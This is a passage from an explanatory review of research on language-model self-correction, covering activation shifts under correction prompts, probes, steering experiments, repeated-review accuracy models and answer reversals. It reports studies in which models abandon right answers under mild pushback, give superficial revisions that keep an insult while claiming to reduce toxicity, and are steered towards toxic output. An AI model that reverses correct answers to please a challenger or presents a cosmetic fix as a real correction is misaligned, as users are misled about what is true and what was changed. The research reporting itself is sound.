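The last row of the table, an extra turn of role play, is a baseline for the effect of a longer conversation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) showed why such a baseline matters in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, where they placed different sentences before a statement and recorded how far its truth score moved. When the probes were trained without any preceding sentences, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often moved Llama 2 7B's score about as much as a relevant sentence did. Training the probes with relevant preceding sentences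 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Added length alone probably did not cause the drop in Gemma's generic margin, which had stayed fairly steady through all the earlier turns, but it is harder to rule out as a contributor to the movement on chakra questions.

### One script and one model

The finding comes from one conversation and one critique, tested on one model. Because the chakras script was off-policy, Gemma accepts blame in the critique for answers it never gave. A better test would have Gemma generate its own answers in the chakras conversation and then write its own critique. Repeating this with several independently generated critiques would show how much the recovery depends on the wording. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would be a natural second model to test, since its topic margin also flipped.

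Lampinen and colleagues also took their measurements only immediately after the critique, when it was the most recent text in the context. Repeating the questions after several more turns, some about chakras and some about other subjects, would show whether the partial recovery lasts and whether the generic margin returns to its earlier level.

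## How other correction prompts shift hidden states

The critique of the chakras conversation was one test on one model. Other researchers have recorded activations during *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model improves an answer through prompting alone, with no new evidence, tool or outside feedback. They mostly used toxic or biased text. In most of these experiments the model had not drifted beforehand, so the results can show which way a correction prompt moves the activations, but usually not whether it returns them to an earlier state.

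### Computing the shift

In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model completed a toxic sentence fragment, and the user then asked for a revision that was "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". In another, the model wrote an action for a character in a short story, and the user asked for a revision that observed social norms. Two further tasks reversed the instructions, asking for toxic text or an immoral action.

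Classifiers scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for the more detailed version of each benign prompt.

| Model | Toxicity, first answer | Toxicity, one revision | Toxicity, four revisions | Moral score, first answer | Moral score, one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 0.850 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.887 | 0.997 |
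| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.867 | 0.989 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.923 | 0.991 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.854 | 0.989 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.856 | 0.994 |

In every model, more than 80% of the fall in toxicity came with the first revision. This fits the chakras result, where a single exchange moved Gemma's activations a long way. The reversed instructions worked at least as well. One request raised Mistral's toxicity from 0.022 to 0.729, and another cut its moral score from 0.909 to 0.010.

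To measure the internal effect, Lee and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and subtracted:

shift = mean activation over the revision − mean activation over the first answer

They averaged this shift over 200 prompts that they did not use for testing. For comparison, they built two *contrastive steering vectors* from texts that the model only reads. The toxicity vector is the mean activation over 4,000 non-toxic texts minus the mean over 4,000 toxic ones. The morality vector comes from 512 pairs, each with a moral and an immoral action in the same situation. Both vectors point towards the benign side.

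Lee and colleagues compared the shift at the last layer with the steering vectors from every layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. They used the last layer's shift because that layer determines the next token. At nearly all layers, the similarity was positive when the prompt asked for benign text and negative when it asked for harmful text. This pattern was strongest for vectors from the final layers. Random vectors averaged a similarity of about 0.001, and a neutral request to make the text "more concise" produced a smaller similarity than the correction prompts. The pattern also held for steering vectors built from entirely different collections of text.

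This is good evidence that the shift has a meaningful direction, but the two averages come from different texts. A revision without insults contains less toxic words, which the model would probably represent as less toxic wherever they appeared. Some of the shift may therefore come from reading a different answer rather than from any lasting effect of the prompt. Pasting the revision into a new chat and measuring its activations there would separate these two effects. Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring the same questions and answers at every point in the conversation.

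Another way to avoid this problem is to measure before the model has written a revision. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by recording activations at an instruction appended to the model's reasoning, such as "Wait". The difference between activations at instructions that trigger reflection and at those that don't gives a direction for reflection. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the instructions still differ in wording.

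### Adding the shift without the prompt

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the shift could change behaviour by itself. They gave the model the original task, with no correction prompt anywhere in the context, and added the shift to the activations at every token of the input:

new activation = old activation + α · r · (shift / length of shift)

Here r is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to r. With α = 0.1, for example, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation vector.

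The injected shift was better than the detailed written prompt at lowering toxicity in all six models and at raising it in five. It was also better than the contrastive vector at producing immoral actions in five models, but it was better at producing toxic text only in Qwen2.5 7B. The comparisons with the prompt favour injection somewhat, because Lee and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and plotted the strongest effect for each model, while the prompt's wording was fixed.

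They conclude that moral self-correction works by steering the model's representations. The injection experiment shows that the shift is enough to change the output, but the prompt might still work mainly through another mechanism. One could test this by keeping the prompt in the context, removing the part of the activations that lies along the shift, and checking whether the revision still improves. More than one mechanism is plausible, because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that steering along a direction for conversational role and adding the word "Wait" both increased self-correction, by nearly independent mechanisms.

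In the reversed tasks, a request for toxic text shifts the activations as clearly as a correction prompt does, but in the opposite direction. This would be surprising if correction prompts worked by restoring a model's normal state. The activations seem to follow whatever the latest instruction asks for. If so, a critique can help undo drift, but a later message that asks for the wrong thing can shift the activations back.

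### Repeated rounds and reversals

Liu, Mao and colleagues showed such a reversal directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024). They repeated a correction instruction for up to ten rounds with a version of Zephyr 7B. To track the concept of toxicity inside the model, they trained a linear probe on a separate set of toxic and harmless comments. They then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with the probe's weights, averaged over all layers.

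Performance levelled off on all six tasks tested. Two of the tasks involved images and used GPT-4, whose activations could not be read. Multiple-choice answers usually stopped improving after the first round, while removing toxicity from text took about six rounds. The concept probed in the activations also settled at a stable level. With instructions to be less toxic, it settled on the non-toxic side, and with instructions to be more toxic, it ended up further towards toxicity than with no correction.

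They then ran a series of positive instructions but inserted a negative one at rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the activations immediately became much more toxic, whatever the earlier rounds had done. Liu and colleagues call the activated concept "irreversible", meaning that it stays positive as long as the instructions do, but the negative instructions reversed it easily. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when Gemma's representations swung back and forth between the two sides of a debate.

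Liu and colleagues propose that correction instructions activate a moral concept, which makes the model less uncertain, and its answers then stop changing. As evidence, they used the change in the probed concept to predict whether uncertainty would rise or fall between two rounds, and were right 83.18% of the time on 400 test questions. This shows that the two are related but not that one causes the other, since both could simply change with the number of rounds.

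The 2024 version also includes a mathematical argument that doesn't hold up. It assumes only two concepts, moral and immoral, and multiplies the probability of the moral one by a factor below 1 in each round. That probability falls towards zero but is supposed to stay above the probability of the immoral one. This is impossible because the two must add up to 1, so they can't both be near zero. The later version, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), relies on the measurements instead.

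### The superficial hypothesis

A probe can give a stable, less toxic reading even when the hidden states have changed only slightly. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), another study from the same group, proposes that self-correction is *superficial*, meaning that it finds a shortcut to a better output without removing much of the immorality from the hidden states. The group tested Mistral 7B on toxic text and on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes and gender bias.

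In the early layers, the activations looked much the same with and without a correction instruction. They separated at around layer 15 on the multiple-choice questions and layer 23 on toxic text, but the gap remained small. On toxic text, the readings ranged from about 0.98 to 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is less toxic.

The two main parts of each layer also behaved differently. Attention became less biased as the rounds went on. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, and many researchers think it stores the model's knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, its output was more biased from the second round onwards than with no correction, even though the model's answers kept their first-round improvement.

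Liu and colleagues also tested an instruction that included the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 0.633 with a general instruction to 1.00, but the hidden states were still somewhat similar to biased statements.

The revisions could also be superficial. In one example, the model's text reported that a footballer had called the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". When asked to make the text less toxic, the model kept the insult and added that many people had found the remark toxic. Liu and colleagues found similar sequences of revisions for 87% of 300 prompts.

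The examples are more persuasive than the size of the gap, but the change from 1.03 to 0.98 may be larger than it looks. The range of the scale suggests a cosine distance, on which 1 means unrelated. Mistral's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so a change of 0.05 is roughly three times that. Lee and colleagues' injections also show that a push along one direction can change the output a great deal. A small reading on a probe is therefore weak evidence that little of importance has changed.

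It is also unclear how much a genuine correction should reduce toxicity in the hidden states. Liu and colleagues expected a substantial reduction. But a model revising an insult still has to process the insult in its context, so some of the remaining toxicity may accurately represent the earlier text.

Later work has mostly supported the hypothesis, but in the 2025 version of the convergence study, Liu and colleagues argue that correction can be both superficial and effective, because the instruction makes the model more certain of an acceptable answer. They suggest that the model's training data may have included similar exchanges.

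Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) added a behavioural test in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*. They showed Mistral 7B two answers from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. It identified the less toxic answer less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity, so it could improve an answer without reliably recognising the improvement. They saw similar results in Gemma 7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

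The same study compared a general instruction with specific feedback from another model. Mistral's average toxicity score was 0.053 with no correction, 0.043 with the general instruction and 0.022 with the feedback. But Liu, Qi and colleagues found that removing the feedback from the input did not make the activations less similar to those for non-toxic example sentences. The correction may have been shallow, or their measure, a similarity averaged over the later layers, may have been too coarse to detect its effect.

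### Corrections during steering

In the experiments so far, a user asked for each correction. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied corrections that a model begins without being asked. They asked Llama 3.3 70B everyday questions, such as how to calculate probability, and steered its activations towards an unrelated topic at every token of its answer, including any correction.

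The researchers chose the topics using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. When they boosted a feature for body positions, the model began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

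Such restarts were rare, occurring in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all steered answers, the model both restarted and improved its answer. Four smaller models improved this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for the features involved by comparing answers paired with their own question against answers paired with the wrong one, which gave 26 candidates. In 146 successful corrections, these features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers with no self-correction. Their activity began to fall as the correction approached, but afterwards it was still 2.1 times the baseline. By contrast, another set of features, chosen because their labels mention things like apologies and mistakes, showed little activity during the off-topic text, became more active just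 before the correction and peaked shortly after it began.

Setting the 26 features to zero reduced restarts by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most restarts still happened without them. About half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 reduced successful corrections from 5.0% to 3.8% of about 240 answers, a difference of roughly three answers.

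A further experiment suggests that reading off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to correct itself, even if it doesn't detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of off-topic answers and had the model continue them with the steering switched off. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, compared with 2% to 3% under steering on the same questions. About 95% of those restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

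An explicit instruction had a more limited effect. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at around half.

Some features remained active after a correction, which resembles the partial recovery in the chakras experiment. But here the steering never stopped, so the features may have stayed active because of the steering and not because the earlier text had a lasting effect. Measuring the same features in the runs with steering switched off would help distinguish these explanations.

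### Moving in a good direction and returning to the clean context

A correction prompt can move activations far along a desirable direction, such as non-toxicity, without returning them to their position in the clean context. In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents non-toxicity and the second represents everything else. The model starts at (3, 0) in the clean context and drifts to (−1, 3), a distance of 5. A correction prompt then moves it to (3, 4). A non-toxicity probe that uses only the first coordinate would show a complete recovery, even though the distance from the clean context has fallen only from 5 to 4.

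A correction can also overshoot. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the model gave its first answer in a new chat that contained only the task. The correction prompt then moved the model away from this clean-context state, towards text less toxic than it would normally write. This is useful for anyone who wants less toxic text, but the model did not return to an earlier state.

The studies differ in what they compared, and only some of the comparisons can say anything about a return.

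| Study | State before the correction | Comparison | Can it show a return to a clean state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Drifted conversation | Same questions and answers in an empty context, after the drift and after the critique | Yes, along one probe direction |
| Lee and colleagues | First answer in a new chat | First answer and revision | No |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated rounds | New chat | Successive rounds, along a probe for toxicity or bias | No |
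| Liu and colleagues, superficial hypothesis | New chat | With and without a correction instruction | No |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Steered off topic | Off-topic text, corrected text and answers with no self-correction | Partly, for 26 features |

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also compared clean and recovered states directly, but without asking its models for a correction. The researchers inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the working that reasoning models write out before giving a final answer, then let the model continue. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in the working but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases.

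Phan and colleagues then took 1,000 questions that a model had answered correctly both with and without the inserted mistake, and trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the context contained the mistake. On new questions, the probe distinguished the two contexts almost perfectly in all four models they tested, with an AUROC between 0.996 and 1.000, even though the final answers were equally correct.

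Near-perfect separation shows that the difference is consistent but doesn't measure its size. Some of the difference may come from how the model worded the two answers, or from the mistake still being in the context. Phan and colleagues argue that it also reflects error detection. They found that recovered and unrecovered answers had different activations even though both followed corrupted working. Adding the average difference between recovered and clean answers to the activations also made the models better at spotting mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

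If they are right, part of the gap between a recovered state and a clean one lets the model answer correctly while an error is still in its context. Forcing the activations back to their clean-context values could then make the answers worse. The same may be true of a conversation after a critique, so a remaining gap in the activations is a reason to test the later answers but doesn't prove that they are still wrong.

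## Whether the critique finds the error and the revision fixes it

To correct a wrong answer, a model has to notice the error (detection) and then produce a right answer in its place (repair). It can do one without the other. A critique can also lead the model to abandon a right answer, and these losses have to be subtracted from the gains.

### Detection and repair on trivia questions

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured error detection and correction separately in Gemma 3 27B, the model from the chakras experiment. Gemma first answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words each, with instructions not to give any reasoning. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N" as a reply. In a third, they added this verdict and asked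 Gemma what it believed the correct answer was. They had the model pick its most probable token at every step, so random sampling could not make the second answer better than the first.

Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but it also confirmed 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. For 100 typical questions, in rounded numbers, the process runs like this:

1. Gemma gets 76 right and 24 wrong.
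2. Asked to verify, it flags 7 of the 24 wrong answers and approves the other 17. It also rejects one or two right answers.
3. It changes practically all of the 7 errors it flagged (97% in the full data) and about 5 of the 17 it approved (27%).
4. Between 28% and 40% of the changed answers come out right, and Gemma's verdict makes little difference to this rate. About 4 of the 12 changes therefore repair the answer, and the other 8 replace one wrong answer with another.
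5. Gemma loses about one of its right answers and finishes with 79.

The loss in the last step is inferred from the significance test that Kumaran and colleagues report, which depends only on the questions whose answers switched between right and wrong. The test result implies that, of the 7,227 questions, about 310 went from wrong to right and about 40 went from right to wrong.

Of the 21 answers that are wrong at the end, Gemma never changed 12 and changed 8 without correcting them, so both steps limit its accuracy. If it had changed all 24 initial wrong answers and corrected a third of them, it would have finished with about 83 right answers. If it had corrected every wrong answer it changed, it would have finished with about 87.

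When Gemma flags an answer, the answer is wrong about five times in six. But a user learns very little when Gemma approves an answer, because approval raises the chance that the answer is right only from 76% to 81%.

Some of the gain may come from reasoning rather than checking. Gemma had to give its first answer without reasoning, but its second answers were usually longer and often included some reasoning. A control that asked the question again with reasoning allowed, without showing the first answer, would measure this effect.

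Whether a model fixes an error depends heavily on what it already knows. For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one written by another model and attributed it to a "candidate", which itself affects the response. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible wrong answers and 2% of the absurd ones. When it changed an answer, the new one was right 83% to 89% of the time, largely because Gemma had originally answered most of these questions correctly.

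A drifted conversation may resemble this case more than it resembles ordinary trivia errors. Gemma had answered most of the chakra questions correctly in an empty context, so it had the information to fix most of its errors, but it may have had no cue that those answers were wrong.

### A judgement formed before the request

Gemma's activations predict its verdict before the request to verify appears in the prompt. A line break separates the answer from the request, and because of the causal mask, the activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request. Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe on these activations at layer 30 of 62, and it predicted the later "Y" or "N" with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC for predicting which ones Gemma would flag was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for a prediction based on Gemma's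 stated confidence and the probabilities of its answer tokens.

The probe was much worse at predicting which errors Gemma could fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe's AUROC was a weak 0.614, though the outward signals did no better than chance. Results were similar for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the outward signals.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal using a distinction from the neuroscience of decision-making. In a *first-order* account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines how confident the system is in it. For a language model, this signal would be the probability of the tokens it chose. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can disagree with the choice. The researchers compare this to recognising that a name is wrong without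 being able to recall the right one.

They argue that a purely first-order system cannot detect its own errors, because its chosen answer is always the one it rates highest. This is a little too strong. A system that gives its best answer a probability of 30% can infer that the answer is probably wrong, even if it has no better candidate. The measurements are more persuasive than the argument. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would flag (AUROC 0.481), but its stated confidence did (0.737). Gemma must therefore have been using some other information.

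To test whether the signal at the line break influences the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used *activation patching*, which disrupts a model's computation and then restores part of it to measure that part's effect. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the vectors for the answer tokens with averages, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging. Gemma's sensitivity to errors, on a scale where zero means that verdicts are unrelated to correctness, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. With the averages still in place, restoring only the original activation at the line break in layer 30 recovered 74% of the lost sensitivity.

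The signal at the line break is thus enough to support most error detection, but Gemma does not need it. Averaging out the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, disrupting that token reduced sensitivity to 0.82, and disrupting both reduced it to 0.31. Probes could also read the verdict at some later positions where patching had no effect, so the model may not use every signal that a probe can read.

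When asked to check an answer, a model therefore partly reports an assessment it made as it finished the answer. This fits the suggestion by Barak and colleagues that a model reporting on itself can draw on results it never put into words. It also limits what the request can achieve, because the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the eventual verdict but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right, so Gemma mostly approves the errors it missed the first time. Different wording may make a model more willing to admit doubt without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

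A written critique can do more than a one-letter verdict because the model can redo a sum or compare two claims as it writes. Kumaran and colleagues asked each question on its own, but in a drifted conversation the early assessment would form in the same context that produced the bad answer. The factuality margin on chakra questions reversed in that context, so the assessment might be wrong in the same direction.

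### Repeated rounds and their ceiling

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two numbers to model what happens when a language model reviews its answers repeatedly. The keep rate k is the chance that a right answer is still right after a round. The repair rate r is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, counting all wrong answers, including those the model leaves unchanged. Gemma changed 49% of its wrong answers and got about 36% of those right, so its r was about 18%.

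If a(t) is the accuracy after round t, then

a(t) = k · a(t−1) + r · (1 − a(t−1))

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the model repairs. Accuracy stops changing when gains and losses balance. Writing a* for that level and putting it on both sides gives a* = k · a* + r · (1 − a*), and therefore

a* = r / (1 − k + r)

Subtracting the equation for a* from the one for a(t) shows how accuracy gets there:

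a(t) − a* = (k − r) · (a(t−1) − a*)

Each round multiplies the distance from a* by k − r, which is normally between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues call a* an upper bound, but it is a ceiling only for a model that starts below it. A model that starts above it gets worse. With k = 90% and r = 20%, a* is 0.2 / 0.3, or 66.7%, and two starting points give these accuracies:

| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
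|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The model reviews its work equally well in both columns, but on the easier set it has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. Review is therefore risky for accurate models. A model with 95% accuracy that loses 2% of its right answers has to repair 38% of its wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

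Yang and colleagues estimated k and r from a single round and predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models on eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. When the researchers artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that k and r stay constant. A model repairs its easy errors first, so the errors that remain should be harder. Gemma's rates on trivia would put its accuracy ceiling at about 96%, which is implausible for a model that doesn't know many of the answers. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, provide a clearer counterexample. They asked models to work out what compression programs would produce, then to critique and revise their answers for two rounds. The loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the true one,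 so the models could not lose a right answer. Most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy levelled off far below 100%, whereas the formula with k fixed at 100% predicts a steady climb to 100%.

The theory also assumes that the model receives only the latest answer in each round. In an ordinary chat, its input includes all its earlier answers and critiques, which could change both rates from one round to the next.

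### The dispute over reasoning tasks

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known report of self-review making answers worse. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and answered again without outside feedback. Accuracy fell in nearly every test.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
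|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | School mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Earlier studies found large gains on the same kinds of question, but they used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Stopping at the right answer guarantees that the model keeps every correct answer, so even random guesses among the remaining options would raise its score on multiple-choice questions.

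"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options were often loosely relevant, and asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. The paper also found that some of the gains reported for Self-Refine came from a vague first request. In one constrained writing task, stating the requirements fully at the start raised the first answer's score to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

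Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributed failures of self-correction to the prompts and the sampling. Huang and colleagues had told some models to "find problems" with their answers, which implies that the answers have problems. In one example, GPT-3.5 is asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses a field. When asked to find problems with this answer, it notes that snakes also live elsewhere and switches to a tropical forest. When asked instead to verify whether its answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps the field.

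Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks, always using the most probable next token. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with the "find problems" prompts and to 86.7% when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, but rose to 89.7% with neutral wording. Neutral wording raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points across the four models.

This explains the harm well, but it is weak evidence that the models can usefully correct themselves, because the neutral prompt seems mainly to have stopped them from discarding right answers. Random sampling cannot fully explain the harm, because Huang and colleagues turned it off for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and both still got worse.

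The request in the chakras experiment, to report anything problematic, also favours finding faults. That bias does little harm when nearly every answer on the topic is wrong, because there are few right answers to spoil. In a conversation where most answers are right, the same request could do more harm than good.

### Reversals under challenge

"Are you sure?" gives a model even less information than a request to find problems. In the recurrence, it can lower the keep rate while barely raising the repair rate, as bare criticism did in Tran's trivia experiments. Saadat and Nemzer point out that a user could exploit this by challenging a model repeatedly until it changes its answer.

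Newer models still reverse their answers when challenged, though how often they do so varies widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short exchanges with eleven commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each exchange consisted of a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the pushback, because models sometimes change their answers without it. On moral questions, a mild challenge that named no alternative made Claude Haiku 4.5 change its answer 21.7 percentage points more often than in the control. For GPT-5 mini the difference was 4.7 points, but it rose to 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion.

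The effect of the mild challenge was 36.5 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where they all agreed. A reversal may therefore mean that the model had no settled answer before the challenge. *Who Flips?* found that models faced with plausible arguments for wrong answers reversed more often on moral disputes and law than on mathematics.

A high reversal rate is not always bad. On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Counting reversals alone would not distinguish the two models, so researchers testing self-correction have to report right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately.

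### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models do much of their self-correction in the working before their answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested self-correction on mathematics. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, such as a wrong overtime rate, and then let the first model continue as if it had made the error itself.

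With a planted error, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with 96.4% without one. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smallest models solved about one problem in ten. Another reasoning model, QwQ 32B, solved 66.4% when it continued its own working but 24.0% when another model had written the opening, so its checking seems to depend on a familiar style of text.

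These results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues. Every solution contained an error, so the experiment measured whether the models fixed wrong answers but not whether they kept right ones. Silver and colleagues also warn that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

A separate request for a revision can still help newer models, especially when they can check the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. In one, the model had to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to verify. The table gives keep and repair rates calculated from the paper's counts, and the accuracy that repeated rounds would approach if those rates stayed constant.

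| Model | Task | Before | Kept | Repaired | After | a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 75.6% | 100% | 74% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | Logical formulas | 34.6% | 94% | 50% | 65.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, multiple choice | 84.0% | 97% | 25% | 85.1% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 62% | 20% | 34.5% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Expert questions, multiple choice | 13.5% | 37% | 17% | 20.0% | 22% |

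Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every right answer on the formulas but lost more than a third of its right answers on the multiple-choice reasoning questions, so the keep rate depends on the task as much as on the model. DeepSeek V3.1 lost most of its right answers on the expert questions but still improved, because it had few to begin with. Gemini 3 Pro gained little, perhaps because it had already corrected most of the errors it could in its first answer. Within the reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the types of problems whose answers were easier to verify.

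They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected in the word game Codenames. When asked to reconsider, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It was changing nearly every clue rather than using the review to tell good clues from bad ones.

The same thing can happen in a reasoning model's chain of thought without the user asking for a check. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Most of this extra checking only adds time. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the term "harmful overthinking" only for cases where the model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one.

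Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 answered a competition problem correctly with a shorter reasoning limit and incorrectly with a longer one. In 67.5% of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220, then changed it to 198 after flagging a possible overcount. The sample contains only failures, so it shows how reversals happen but not how often.

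Reasoning models may already have the information they need to stop in time. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that their hidden states encode whether an answer is correct, but that the models don't reliably use this information to check themselves early. Gemma showed a similar shortfall in the trivia results.

Training can change how a model reconsiders its answers. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) split each practice solution at the points where the model committed to an answer, then rewarded the stretches of reasoning that led to right answers and penalised those that led to wrong ones. In effect, this trains the keep rate and the repair rate together. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote that it was changing approach 41% less often than one trained with the best standard method, and its average accuracy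 on four mathematics benchmarks was higher, at 59.5% compared with 58.1%. The gain was uneven, and accuracy on the 2025 edition of one competition was lower, at 47.5% compared with 50.3%.

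## Presenting the answer as the model's own or as someone else's

A user who wants a model to criticise its answer can leave the answer in the assistant's turn and ask for a review, or paste it into a user message in the same conversation or a new one. This choice changes the answer's *attribution* but not its wording. An answer in the assistant's turn is presented as the model's own, while a pasted answer is presented as someone else's. Models tend to find fewer faults in text that appears in their own turn. The size of this effect depends on who wrote the text and what the model is asked to do with it.

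### The same error in two places

Ken Tsui built *Self-Correction Bench* to separate two reasons why a model might not correct an error. It may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge but not check the answer. Each test puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model has to continue an assistant reply that begins "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn without correcting the sum in the first version, but corrects it in the second.

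The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of its corrections that a model loses when the error moves from the user's turn to its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

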